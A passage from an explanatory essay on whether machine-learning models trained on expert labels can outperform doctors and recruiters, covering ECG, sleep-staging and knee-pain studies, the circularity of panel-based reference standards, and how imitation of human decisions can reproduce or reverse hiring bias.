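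In the later study, the network again had a lower F1 for ventricular tachycardia because of its false alarms, although it found 94.1 per cent of the cases and the average cardiologist found 78.4 per cent. Hannun and colleagues reviewed 16 recordings that the network had wrongly labelled as ventricular tachycardia. In seven, the committee had chosen a slower rhythm that differs only in having a heart rate below 100 beats per minute, yet the rate reached 100 for part of the recording. If those seven labels were changed, the network's F1 would be 0.82 and the cardiologists' 0.77. However, the researchers found these labels by reviewing the network's apparent mistakes. A fair correction would also require reviewing the cardiologists' apparent mistakes, which might raise their scores too.

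The network and the cardiologists tended to confuse the same pairs of rhythms. For example, both mistook a rhythm that starts in an unusual part of the upper chambers for a normal one. The network may have learned this error from its labels, or a 30-second recording from a single electrode may not contain enough information to tell the two rhythms apart.

Other claims about ECG networks are less well founded. *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a network with an F1 score of 0.863 as better than cardiologists, whose score it gives as 0.780. The cardiologists' score appears to come from Hannun and colleagues, whose cardiologists read different recordings from those used to test the network. The review also covers a more direct comparison from 2020, in which a network tested by Zhu and colleagues correctly diagnosed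 658 of 828 new ECGs, while physicians with more than 12 years of experience averaged 621.

### Sleep staging

Sleep staging is a good test for imitation models because experts disagree a lot and researchers have often measured how much. An expert labels each 30-second stretch of a night's brain-wave and eye-movement recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three other stages (N1, N2 and N3). According to *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights* (2026), experts typically agree on 82 to 83 per cent of these stretches.

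Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, trained networks of three designs on up to 27,494 sleep recordings and averaged their predictions. They tested the combined networks on recordings from outside the training data, taken from 25 healthy people and 55 people with obstructive sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Five physicians from three sleep centres had labelled the sleep stages in each recording. For the healthy people, the networks' F1 score, averaged over the five stages, was 85.2 per cent against the physicians' consensus, while the best individual physician scored 80.8 per cent. For the people with apnoea, the figures were 80.2 and 75.9 per cent.

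Beating the best physician meets the strong standard, at least when the consensus is taken as the right answer. But the result involves two kinds of averaging. Each network averages over the people who scored its training data, and the final prediction averages over networks that make different mistakes. The combination did better than the individual networks in 94.9 per cent of comparisons. The networks tended to disagree with each other where the physicians did, so their disagreement could flag stretches for a person to check.

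A later study, *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations* (2026), found no such advantage. It compared a neural network and four human scorers against consensus labels for 27 recordings. The network's kappa was 0.864, higher than that of only one scorer; the scorers' kappas ranged from 0.859 to 0.880. The network did worse than all four on wakefulness, N1 and REM sleep.

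The human scorers in this study had less room for improvement. Their F1 scores, averaged over the five stages, were between 87 and 89 per cent, well above the best physician's in either of Dei Rossi and colleagues' test sets. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different recordings and formed the consensus differently. But the pattern fits the small gains from modelling consistent judges.

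N1, the lightest stage of sleep, remains difficult even for recent systems. *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* (2026) reports on a wearable device used by people with insomnia symptoms. Across 38 recordings, the device agreed with the consensus of three experts on 85.6 per cent of the stretches. Agreement was 98.2 per cent for N3 but only 57.9 per cent for N1.

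### From test recordings to patients

Gulshan, Krause, Hannun, Dei Rossi and their colleagues tested their networks on existing images or recordings. Only some of these, such as the images from the French eye hospitals and the outside sleep recordings, came from places that had supplied no training data. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2026) notes that independent prospective tests of heart-rhythm networks, in which researchers follow new patients, are still limited. It cautions against treating Hannun and colleagues' result as proof that their network outperforms doctors in routine practice.

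Doctors in these tests often had less information than they would have in a clinic. A cardiologist who sees only 30 seconds of the recording from one electrode can't ask about the patient's symptoms or look at the rest of the recording. Some of the network's advantage could disappear if doctors had that information.

Hannun and colleagues deliberately included many recordings of unusual rhythms, and they warn that F1 scores would be different in the general population, where those rhythms are rarer. A two-week patch recording contains about 40,000 30-second stretches. If a network wrongly reported a dangerous rhythm in 1 per cent of them, a healthy patient's recording would produce about 400 false alarms. Hannun and colleagues suggest that further processing may be necessary before anyone uses the network on such long recordings, because cardiologists probably rely on context and their knowledge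 of how common each rhythm is.

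## How can superiority be measured when people's judgments are the yardstick?

A model trained on doctors' labels learns to give the typical opinion. If researchers score it against the typical opinion of a panel, it will do well whether or not that opinion is correct, and it can outscore someone who is always right. Researchers can partly avoid this circularity, but collecting more opinions alone won't reveal a mistake that most doctors share.

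Some questions have no right answer apart from people's opinions. Cunningham argues that a sentence has a given meaning only if the average person believes it does, so a computer can hardly understand it better than everybody. Content moderation is similar, because the correct decision is usually whatever most paid raters or a senior employee would choose. A model can still beat individual raters on such tasks by being more consistent, or beat amateurs when experts set the standard. But whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a panel's verdict is only a substitute for the answer.

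### A perfect diagnostician against a panel of three

Suppose three doctors each judge whether scans show a tumour. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of the scans and exactly two on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right on 89.6 per cent. Researchers who don't know the true answers use the majority's verdict as the reference standard.

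| Who is scored | Actually right | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reproduces the majority | 89.6% | 100% |
| A perfect diagnostician | 100% | 89.6% |
| A member of the panel | 80% | 84.0% |
| An equally good outside doctor | 80% | 73.8% |

The perfect diagnostician is marked wrong whenever the majority is wrong. A panel member agrees with the majority on the 52 per cent of scans where the vote is unanimous and on two-thirds of the rest, so the member scores 84 per cent. The outside doctor agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, and so scores 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or 73.8 per cent.

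The panel member scores 10 points more than an equally skilled outsider because the member's own vote helped to set the standard, and this can hide a model's superiority. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time and errs independently of the panel would score 77.7 per cent, which looks worse than all three panel members. Compared with equally skilled outside doctors, it would lead by 4 points, close to its true lead of 5. The heart-rhythm study compared its model with outside doctors, but the main retinopathy study did not.

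In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had no outside doctor's opinions for a set of about 200,000 mammogram results, so they simulated a doctor by drawing at random from the opinions used to set the reference standard. When the original two readers agreed, the simulated doctor always scored 100 per cent. The model's lower score on those cases therefore doesn't show how it compares with a real outside doctor.

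A model could not score 100 per cent on new scans if the panel's mistakes were all independent lapses, because nothing in a scan would show which doctors would get it wrong. Its best strategy would be to give the right answer every time, which would score 89.6 per cent on average. To do better, the model would need to have seen the test labels, or the panel's mistakes would have to depend on something visible in the scans.

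Suppose, then, that one scan in ten contains a harmless shadow that 90 per cent of doctors mistake for a tumour. On all other scans, each doctor is right 90 per cent of the time. An imitation model that always gives the typical opinion is wrong about every shadow and right about everything else. The majority of three doctors gives the typical opinion on 97.2 per cent of scans, which leads to these scores:

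| Who is scored | Actually right | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| The imitation model | 90% | 97.2% |
| A perfect diagnostician | 100% | 87.8% |
| An outside doctor | 82% | 87.8% |

The model really is better than the outside doctor, and its measured lead is about right. But we can't tell from the scores whether that doctor makes mistakes or never does. Opinion-based reference standards can therefore support the claim that a model beats typical doctors, but they mark down any model or person who corrects an error those doctors share.

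### Asking other experts

One remedy is to have a separate, more expert panel set the reference standard. This prevents the doctors being compared from voting on their own answers, and better experts may recognise a shadow that those doctors misread. But the experts may have learned the same misconception or disagree among themselves.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much a new panel of graders can change a study's conclusion. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect network. Measured against the labels that came with the X-rays, the students' accuracy was 60.4 per cent without help and 65.3 per cent with it. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. They classed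 23 images as grade 1, which is too doubtful to count as either healthy or arthritic. On the other 27 images, help raised accuracy only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

The network had learned from labels in the same collection as the original test labels, so the larger gain may partly reflect students adopting its errors and being marked correct. But the new panel is weak evidence that the old labels were wrong. Before its members discussed the images, their agreement on the full scale had a kappa of only 0.18, not far above chance. They also gave higher grades on average than the original readers, so the two groups may simply use different thresholds. Dropping almost half the images also made any real benefit harder to detect. Baltay and colleagues therefore call their panel a competing standard, not a proven improvement.

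Pathologists' opinions raise similar problems. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study in which a program's measured accuracy on breast tissue depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. Adding a senior adjudicator doesn't remove this dependence. Elangovan and colleagues recommend treating the adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

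### Leaving the compared doctor out

Without a second panel, researchers can score each doctor against colleagues only. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborn babies, describes one method that uses each human rater in turn as the reference for the other raters and the model.

This works well when mistakes are independent. In the first example, two doctors agree with each other on 68 per cent of scans. A model that is right 89.6 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the doctors', agrees with each doctor on 73.8 per cent, and a perfect diagnostician on 80 per cent, so the ranking is correct. But in the shadow example, the imitation model agrees with each doctor on 90 per cent of scans and the perfect diagnostician on only 82 per cent. Leaving a doctor out removes the advantage of having voted, but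 it does not correct for errors the doctors share.

The model and the doctors must also be measured against the same kind of reference. Another test in the seizure paper compares how often the raters agree with one another to how often the model agrees with their majority. This favors the model, because a majority is less noisy than an individual and so easier to agree with. In the first example, a reader who was right only 73 per cent of the time would agree with the majority on 68 per cent of scans, as often as the better doctors agree with one another.

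Even a study that uses several standards may lack a neutral one. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of how experts detect brief awakenings in sleep recordings, used two. The first was a set of routine clinical labels that the model had also been trained on, which the paper concedes may favour the model. The second combined the participants' own unaided answers, so the people being compared also helped set the standard.

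### Using disagreement as information

Researchers can estimate how reliable the reference standard is by having cases read more than once. A second reading by the same doctor reveals lapses, and readings by several doctors show which cases they disagree on.

Elangovan and colleagues start from the share of experts who agree with the majority on a case. If that share is 60 per cent, another expert will match the majority about 60 per cent of the time, while a coin toss will match it 50 per cent of the time. On 100 such cases, the expert has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more. A test of contested cases therefore can't separate experts from novices very well.

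They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists read the same images, as did general-purpose AI models including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These models are not pure imitations of radiologists, but the scoring problem is the same. The contrast was clearest in spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. On the 345 images where all five labellers agreed, the outside radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 both scored 0.76. On the 50 images where the labellers split three to two, the outside radiologists scored 0.72 and the two models scored 0.75 and 0.74. The radiologists still had higher simple accuracy on those 50 images, at 67 per cent against 62 and 60.

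In identifying enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 0.02 in F1 overall, but by 0.35 on images where the labellers were unanimous. The 0.35 gap is unreliable because only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed the condition. Splitting results by labeller agreement is useful only if each group has enough positive cases.

Unanimous labels can also be wrong. In the shadow example, the three doctors agree on 73 per cent of scans, and about a tenth of these labels are wrong.

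Statistical methods try to go further by estimating each reader's accuracy without knowing any true answers. The best-known family, Dawid–Skene models, infers readers' error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. In the simplest case, two doctors who are each right with probability *a* and err independently will agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If they agree on 68 per cent of scans and do better than chance, *a* must be 0.8, which is their true accuracy in the first example. In the shadow example, doctors agree on 82 per cent of scans, so the same formula puts their accuracy at 90 per cent when it is actually 82. This reasoning would also rate the imitation model as 100 per cent accurate and the perfect diagnostician as 90 per cent accurate. More elaborate methods can allow for some dependence between readers, but they need assumptions about it that agreement alone can't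 confirm. According to the breast-pathology paper, the result is a construct of the statistical model and not a verified biological fact.

### Biopsies and follow-up

When biopsies or later diagnoses set the standard, a model that correctly ignores the harmless shadow gets credit for it, whatever a panel thought.

Doctors usually order a biopsy only when something looks suspicious, which creates the selective-labels problem that also arises in bail decisions. If every reader overlooks a tumour, nobody takes a sample, and a model that flags it appears to have raised a false alarm. Following all the patients for several years would find many of these cases, but a cancer diagnosed in the fourth year may not have been present when the scan was made. It is also hard to tell whether a patient who does well after treatment needed it.

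### Knee pain as the reference standard

Patients can supply the reference standard when the question is how they feel. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues used patients' reports to test whether the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard measure of arthritis on knee X-rays, misses causes of pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade doesn't capture. The grade dates from the 1950s, and its developers studied white British populations.

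The researchers used X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, from the same US collection that Baltay and colleagues later used. Patients had rated the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone, using 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients. As a secondary task during training, the network predicted 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the grade. They then tested it on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295 patients.

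The network's score explained 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the radiologists' grade. To see how the choice of measure affected the racial gap, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted pain from a patient's racial group and one measure of severity. The weight on racial group is the gap in pain that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure.

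| Gap in pain score | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 points | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 points | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

For the racial gap, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 3 to 16 per cent for the grade and 33 to 56 per cent for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The network's score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which means the network was not simply detecting patients' race from their X-rays. It also predicted pain better than the grade at each of the five recruitment sites when the researchers trained it on the other four. Networks trained on a diverse group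 of patients reduced the racial gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times as much for one trained on the same number of images without any Black patients.

When the researchers sorted this network's scores into five levels, each with as many knees as the matching radiologists' grade, the two agreed on only 49 per cent of knees. A study that treated the radiologists' grade as correct would have marked the network wrong about half the time, hiding the fact that it predicted pain better. Because the network was trained on outcomes, its success isn't evidence that imitation can outperform radiologists.

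However, the grade describes visible arthritis, and nobody asked the radiologists to predict pain, so the comparison was not on the same task. If asked, they might have done better than the grade. Both measures also left most of the variation in pain unexplained. Kelli Allen, a rheumatology researcher who was not involved, said in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that X-rays will never map perfectly onto pain, however people score them.

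Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that the study shows the pain is in the knee and "not somewhere else", but the evidence doesn't go that far. More than half of the racial gap remained after the adjustment, and a feature that predicts pain need not cause it. Years of heavy work, for instance, could leave marks on a knee and also worsen pain in other ways. The researchers ruled out some such explanations, including body weight, but could not tell which features of the X-rays the network used.

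They also simulated a rule that would make a knee eligible for replacement surgery if it had both severe pain and severe arthritis. Using the network's score instead of the grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11 to 22 per cent. The researchers call this analysis speculative, and no one has tested whether the extra operations would relieve pain.

Every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much rarer, according to slides about the study on the National Academies website. This helps explain why researchers so often use doctors' opinions instead.

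### What a claim of superiority should report

A reader can judge a claim that a model outperforms doctors only if the study answers several questions:

- Who set the reference standard, what information did they have, and had they seen the model's answers? Did any of them also label the training data or take part as a compared doctor?
- How many experts judged each case, how often did they agree, and what happened to the cases they could not settle?
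- Did the doctors and the model see the same information, and did the researchers score them against the same standard?
- Did the model beat the average doctor, the best doctor or the doctors' combined opinion?
- How uncertain is the difference? With 300 cases, a score of 74 per cent has a margin of about 5 points either way, before allowing for the choice of doctors.
- Does the result hold with a different panel, on cases where experts agree, and on at least some cases with a biopsy, follow-up or other check that doesn't depend on the readers?

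Recent guidance addresses part of this question. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that such studies should disclose. A checklist for the *AUDIT-AI* study lists 40 items in the guideline, 14 of them new for AI. The 2015 version already recommended that researchers name their reference standard, explain how they applied it and give confidence intervals, according to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*. The breast-pathology paper reports that current guidance recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" when labels may be uncertain, and calls for details of the labellers' qualifications and how much they disagreed.

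A study could follow all of these reporting rules and still compare its model with doctors who had voted on the answers, because the rules require researchers to disclose their study design but don't require a particular one. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, warns that the length of STARD-AI may put researchers off and that its effect depends on whether journals and regulators adopt it. The US FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), makes non-binding recommendations.

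## Does averaging remove prejudice and shared mistakes?

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it can make a prejudice worse if most people share it. Suppose 60 per cent of a company's screeners wrongly reject good applicants who have changed careers, while the other 40 per cent accept them. Such an applicant has a 40 per cent chance of an interview if one screener, chosen at random, decides. If three screeners decide by majority vote, the chance falls to 35 per cent. With 11 it is about 25 per cent, and with 101 about 2 per cent. An imitation model that learns what share of screeners would accept each applicant, and follows the majority, rejects all of these applicants, even though 40 per cent of the screeners would correctly accept them.

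Ranking applicants by the model's score can do the same damage without a vote. Suppose career changers and other applicants are equally good and equally common, but the model gives each career changer a 40 per cent chance of acceptance and everyone else a 60 per cent chance. Career changers would make up 40 per cent of the people the screeners accept. If the company instead interviews people in order of score, it reaches no career changers until it has interviewed everyone else. Real applicants also differ in other ways, so the two groups' scores would overlap and the exclusion would be less complete.

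*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a medical school that trained a program to sort applications, using files from years when people had made the selection. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The British Medical Journal commented that it was "merely reflecting" a bias "already in the system". But a program that applies the selectors' average preference every time can strengthen that bias, because it drops the exceptions that individual selectors made.

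### How inconsistent recruiters can help to correct a prejudice

Those exceptions are central to a mathematical argument by the economist Bo Cowgill. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, imagines a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. Applicants of the favoured kind pass the interview with probability *p*₀, and those of the disfavoured kind with a higher probability *p*₁. The recruiter gets a reward *r* if the chosen applicant passes and a private satisfaction *b* from choosing the favoured kind. A random shock *η*, caused by something like the weather or a sports result, also sways each choice. The recruiter picks the better applicant only if

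*r*·*p*₁ + *η* > *r*·*p*₀ + *b*.

Let *q* be how often this happens. Cowgill assumes that *q* is at most one half, so the prejudice usually determines the decision. The shock must be pure noise, unrelated to how good the applicant is. It can come from one recruiter's moods or from differences between recruiters who receive applications at random.

The company's records show who received an offer but not who had an interview, so an applicant whom the recruiter passed over counts as a failure. A model trained on these records learns an offer rate of *q*·*p*₁ for the disfavoured kind and (1 − *q*)·*p*₀ for the favoured kind, and then always chooses the kind with the higher rate. It chooses the better applicants if

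*q* > *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁).

For example, if 20 per cent of favoured applicants and 50 per cent of disfavoured ones would pass the interview, the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent. The table shows the share of chosen applicants who pass.

| How often the recruiter picks the better applicant | Recruiter | Model trained on the recruiter's choices | Model trained on offers |
|---|---|---|---|
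| Never | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the time | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 20% | 50% |

The bottom row has the same 60–40 split as the career changers. A model trained on the recruiter's choices copies the majority choice and does worse than the recruiter, but a model trained on offers learns that the disfavoured applicants do well. In the middle row, too few disfavoured applicants got through for the second model to learn this. Both models do worse than the recruiter there because they remove the lapses that sometimes let a better applicant in.

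The threshold is higher when the two kinds of applicant are closer in quality. If the pass rates were 20 and 25 per cent, the recruiter would have to choose the better applicant more than 44 per cent of the time. Cowgill summarises this as a rule that correcting large biases takes only a little noise. That is right if "large" refers to how much the mistake lowers the pass rate. But a stronger prejudice makes the recruiter choose the better applicant less often, so it takes more noise to reach the same threshold.

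Much of the difficulty comes from counting people who weren't interviewed as failures. If the records showed who was interviewed, the company could train the model on those people alone. With enough data, the model would learn the true pass rates of 20 and 50 per cent even if the recruiter rarely chose the disfavoured kind, but it would learn nothing about that kind if the recruiter never chose them.

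The argument also needs a later stage that judges people fairly. Suppose the interviewers share the prejudice and fail a fraction *δ* of the disfavoured applicants who deserve to pass. Their recorded pass rate drops to *p*₁(1 − *δ*), and once this is no higher than *p*₀, no amount of noise among recruiters can rescue the model. In the example that happens when *δ* reaches 60 per cent. (The general formula is 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁. The paper prints a limit with a plus sign that would always be above 100 per cent, apparently by mistake.)

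Experts' decisions may therefore be poor training data. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than others but also more biased towards their own area of expertise. If so, their decisions contain little of the random variation that a model could use to detect their mistakes.

### The same prejudice can push a model either way

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that prejudice among the people who produced the data can make a model favour the group they were prejudiced against. Whether this happens depends on which label the model is trained to predict and whose cases it learns from.

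Take a group of applicants with identical CVs whose true productivity is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The hiring manager can judge productivity from the interview, but the data don't record what the manager noticed. A fair manager hires everyone above 50. A prejudiced manager hires members of this group only if they are above 70. Three models trained on the records would give the group these scores:

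| What the model learns to predict | Fair manager | Prejudiced manager |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hires the applicant | 50% | 30% |
| Productivity, counting everyone not hired as 0 | 37.5 | 25.5 |
| Productivity of the people hired | 75 | 85 |

The first two models pass on the prejudice. The third reverses it, because applicants who cleared the higher bar were unusually good in ways the CV doesn't show, and the model generalises their success to the whole group. Its score is also less accurate, since the average applicant in the group has a productivity of 50 either way. Reversal means only that the model treats the group more favourably than it would if the manager had been unprejudiced. Rambachan and Roth caution that this doesn't make the model fair.

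The bias reverses only if the manager has private information. If the manager saw only the CV, everyone with the same CV would get the same decision, and there would be nothing extra to credit to the group. Reversal also requires an unbiased measure of productivity, because a supervisor who underrates the group can restore the original bias.

Cowgill's argument uses the label in the second row. Rambachan and Roth say this label makes a model inherit bias, whereas Cowgill says it can reduce bias. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Rambachan and Roth ask whether the group's score falls as the manager becomes more prejudiced. It also falls in Cowgill's example, where stronger prejudice lowers *q*. Cowgill asks whether the model selects more of the disfavoured applicants than the recruiter did. Prejudice can make a model's score too low but still leave it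 high enough to put the better applicants first.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with records of more than 350,000 police searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. Here prejudice means searching Black pedestrians on weaker grounds than white ones. Using half of the searches, they fitted a formula that predicted whether officers would find contraband from the recorded facts and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then applied invented search policies to the people in the other half. Each policy selected half of these people for search by predicted risk, with the threshold lowered for Black pedestrians by a chosen amount, so that they made up between 80 and 95 per cent of those searched. Finally, they trained new models without the stated reasons, which stood in for the officers' private information.

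As the invented policy became more prejudiced, the model trained on what searches found placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. The model trained on search decisions and the one trained on all cases, with unsearched people counted as carrying nothing, both placed more of them there. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data and a simple formula. But the prejudice was invented, so the simulation can't show which effect dominates in real police records.

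### An experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports a field experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. It labelled applicants it had offered a job as successes and everyone else as failures, including people it had never interviewed. The model used education, past employers, listed skills and the words on the CV, but not names, and such models generally excluded demographic facts.

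The label therefore depended on two human decisions. A screener had to choose the applicant for an interview, and the employees who met the applicant then had to support an offer. Those employees knew how the applicant had answered their questions, which the screener didn't, so an offer carried more information than a screener's approval would have. The model imitated the company's hiring process as a whole rather than its screeners. Its training data didn't include how well anyone did the job.

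Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual human screening. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

Human screeners chose about 50 per cent of the model's candidates without any prompting. Automatic interviews added another 30 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent or so withdrew. The screeners would have rejected this extra 30 per cent. Cowgill estimated that 37 per cent of them passed the interview and received an offer, by dividing the difference in offers between the two halves by the difference in interviews. This implies about 11 extra offers for every 100 applicants the model approved.

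According to the paper's abstract, these candidates were 14 per cent more likely to receive an offer than those whom the model and the screeners both rated highly, and 18 per cent more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted. The productivity result is the least secure, because lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work and the sample was small. About 400 people got automatic interviews, so the extra group contained roughly 120 applicants and perhaps 40 eventual hires.

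The paper says that the model increased the hiring of nontraditional candidates and that the gains came from them. This group includes women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges, and people without a referral, previous work experience or a job at a competitor. It also says that the strongest effects came from candidates whom recruiters usually rejected but had judged inconsistently, as the mathematical argument predicts. However, in the 2020 draft, the sections on different kinds of candidates and on the role of noise contain only headings, and some comparisons are left as "X%". In a November CV, Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on offers can find strong applicants whom screeners miss, but the evidence that the screeners' noise made this possible is much weaker.

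### Looking for what the records don't contain

A company can also create the missing evidence on purpose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two ways of choosing interviewees, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the CV alone, and only a tenth of those they interviewed were hired.

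The first model, which the paper calls supervised learning, predicts whether an applicant would be hired after an interview. It learned only from people the firm had interviewed. Li and colleagues avoided training it on recruiters' choices or counting applicants who weren't interviewed as failures, because both methods confuse the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. The label is still partly a human decision, since managers choose whom to hire. Li and colleagues say their results show only how well a model meets the firm's own standards.

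The second model starts from the same prediction but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus.

The bonus is larger for applicants whose combination of education, experience and other recorded facts is rare in the training data. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the model ranks the one with the rarer combination higher. The researchers gave both models new applicants from 2018 and early 2019 in batches of 100. After each batch, they updated each model with the outcomes of the applicants it had selected and the firm had actually interviewed.

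| Who selects the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. The supervised model was much better than recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but it more than halved Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews compared with the recruiters' choices. The exploring model improved hiring by less than the supervised model did, but it more than doubled their share compared with the recruiters' choices. Both models selected more women than the recruiters did. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

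The supervised model's result differs from Rambachan and Roth's, even though it used the label that can reverse prejudice, partly because recruiters at this firm saw little beyond the recorded facts. They therefore had almost none of the private information that reversal depends on. Rambachan and Roth's proof also assumes unlimited data, and here data were scarce. The firm hired only about 500 of these applicants in more than three years, and under 5 per cent of the hires were Black or Hispanic, which left fewer than 30 successful examples from those groups. The exploring model is designed for this kind of shortage.

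To deal with selective labels, Li and colleagues used the results of interviewees with similar CVs to estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. They also checked whether screeners were using private information. Because the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, they could compare strict screeners with lenient ones. The applicants whom strict screeners picked did no better in interviews than those whom lenient screeners picked, so the strict screeners don't seem to have been spotting hidden weaknesses. The study also looked at borderline applicants, whom a lenient screener would interview but a strict one would not. Those whom the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

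This is stronger evidence than a comparison of averages, but it isn't a live trial. In a live trial, the exploring model would have learned from everyone it selected, and its uncertainty would have fallen faster. Its effect on diversity could also fade, because the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gains would not last if the applicants the model favoured turned out to be weaker.

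Li and colleagues also tested imitation directly by training a third model to predict which applicants the recruiters would choose. Among people who had interviews, its score had almost no relationship, or a slightly negative one, with who was hired. Averaging out the noise in the recruiters' choices had not produced sound judgment. The test is a little unfair to the recruiters, because their most useful decisions may have been to reject hopeless applicants, who never reached the interview. For a small group of hires with performance ratings and promotion records, the models trained on hiring outcomes again seemed to predict success better than the imitation model, though Li and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

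### Can a human reviewer catch the model's prejudice?

Employers often leave the final decision to a person, who may simply follow the model. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who weren't told the model's recommendation agreed with it on about 60 per cent of the applicants who hadn't withdrawn. When they knew the model had recommended an interview, they agreed on 85 per cent.

That model was probably right more often than they were, so deferring to it did little harm. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied the more worrying case of prejudiced advice. They had 528 people assess candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations, working with simulated AI models that preferred applicants of particular races. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, covers this line of research at the University of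 Washington. The headline 90 per cent is hard to interpret alone, because people would have agreed with some of the recommendations anyway. The rise from 60 to 85 per cent in Cowgill's experiment is a better measure of influence, although it comes from a different setting.

A model's prejudices also don't have to match those of any one employer. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which, among candidates with identical qualifications, leading language models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. These models learn from text and from the preferences of many raters, so the result can't be traced to one company's past decisions. Learning from a very large number of people hasn't averaged such preferences away.

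A more accurate model is not necessarily a fairer one. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, reports a field experiment that followed applicants into the labour market. It finds that an AI assessment predicted their later employment success substantially better than human recruiters did, and that the recruiters showed several cognitive biases. But employment success depends on other employers' choices. If those employers share a prejudice, a model can predict their decisions very well by reproducing it.

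### Three kinds of error

Before training a model on past decisions, an organisation can check which kinds of error they are likely to contain.

| Error | How to find it | What a model of the decisions does | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People err in different directions | Give several people the same cases and see where they disagree | Removes much of the error | Averaging, or a vote if the right answer is the most popular |
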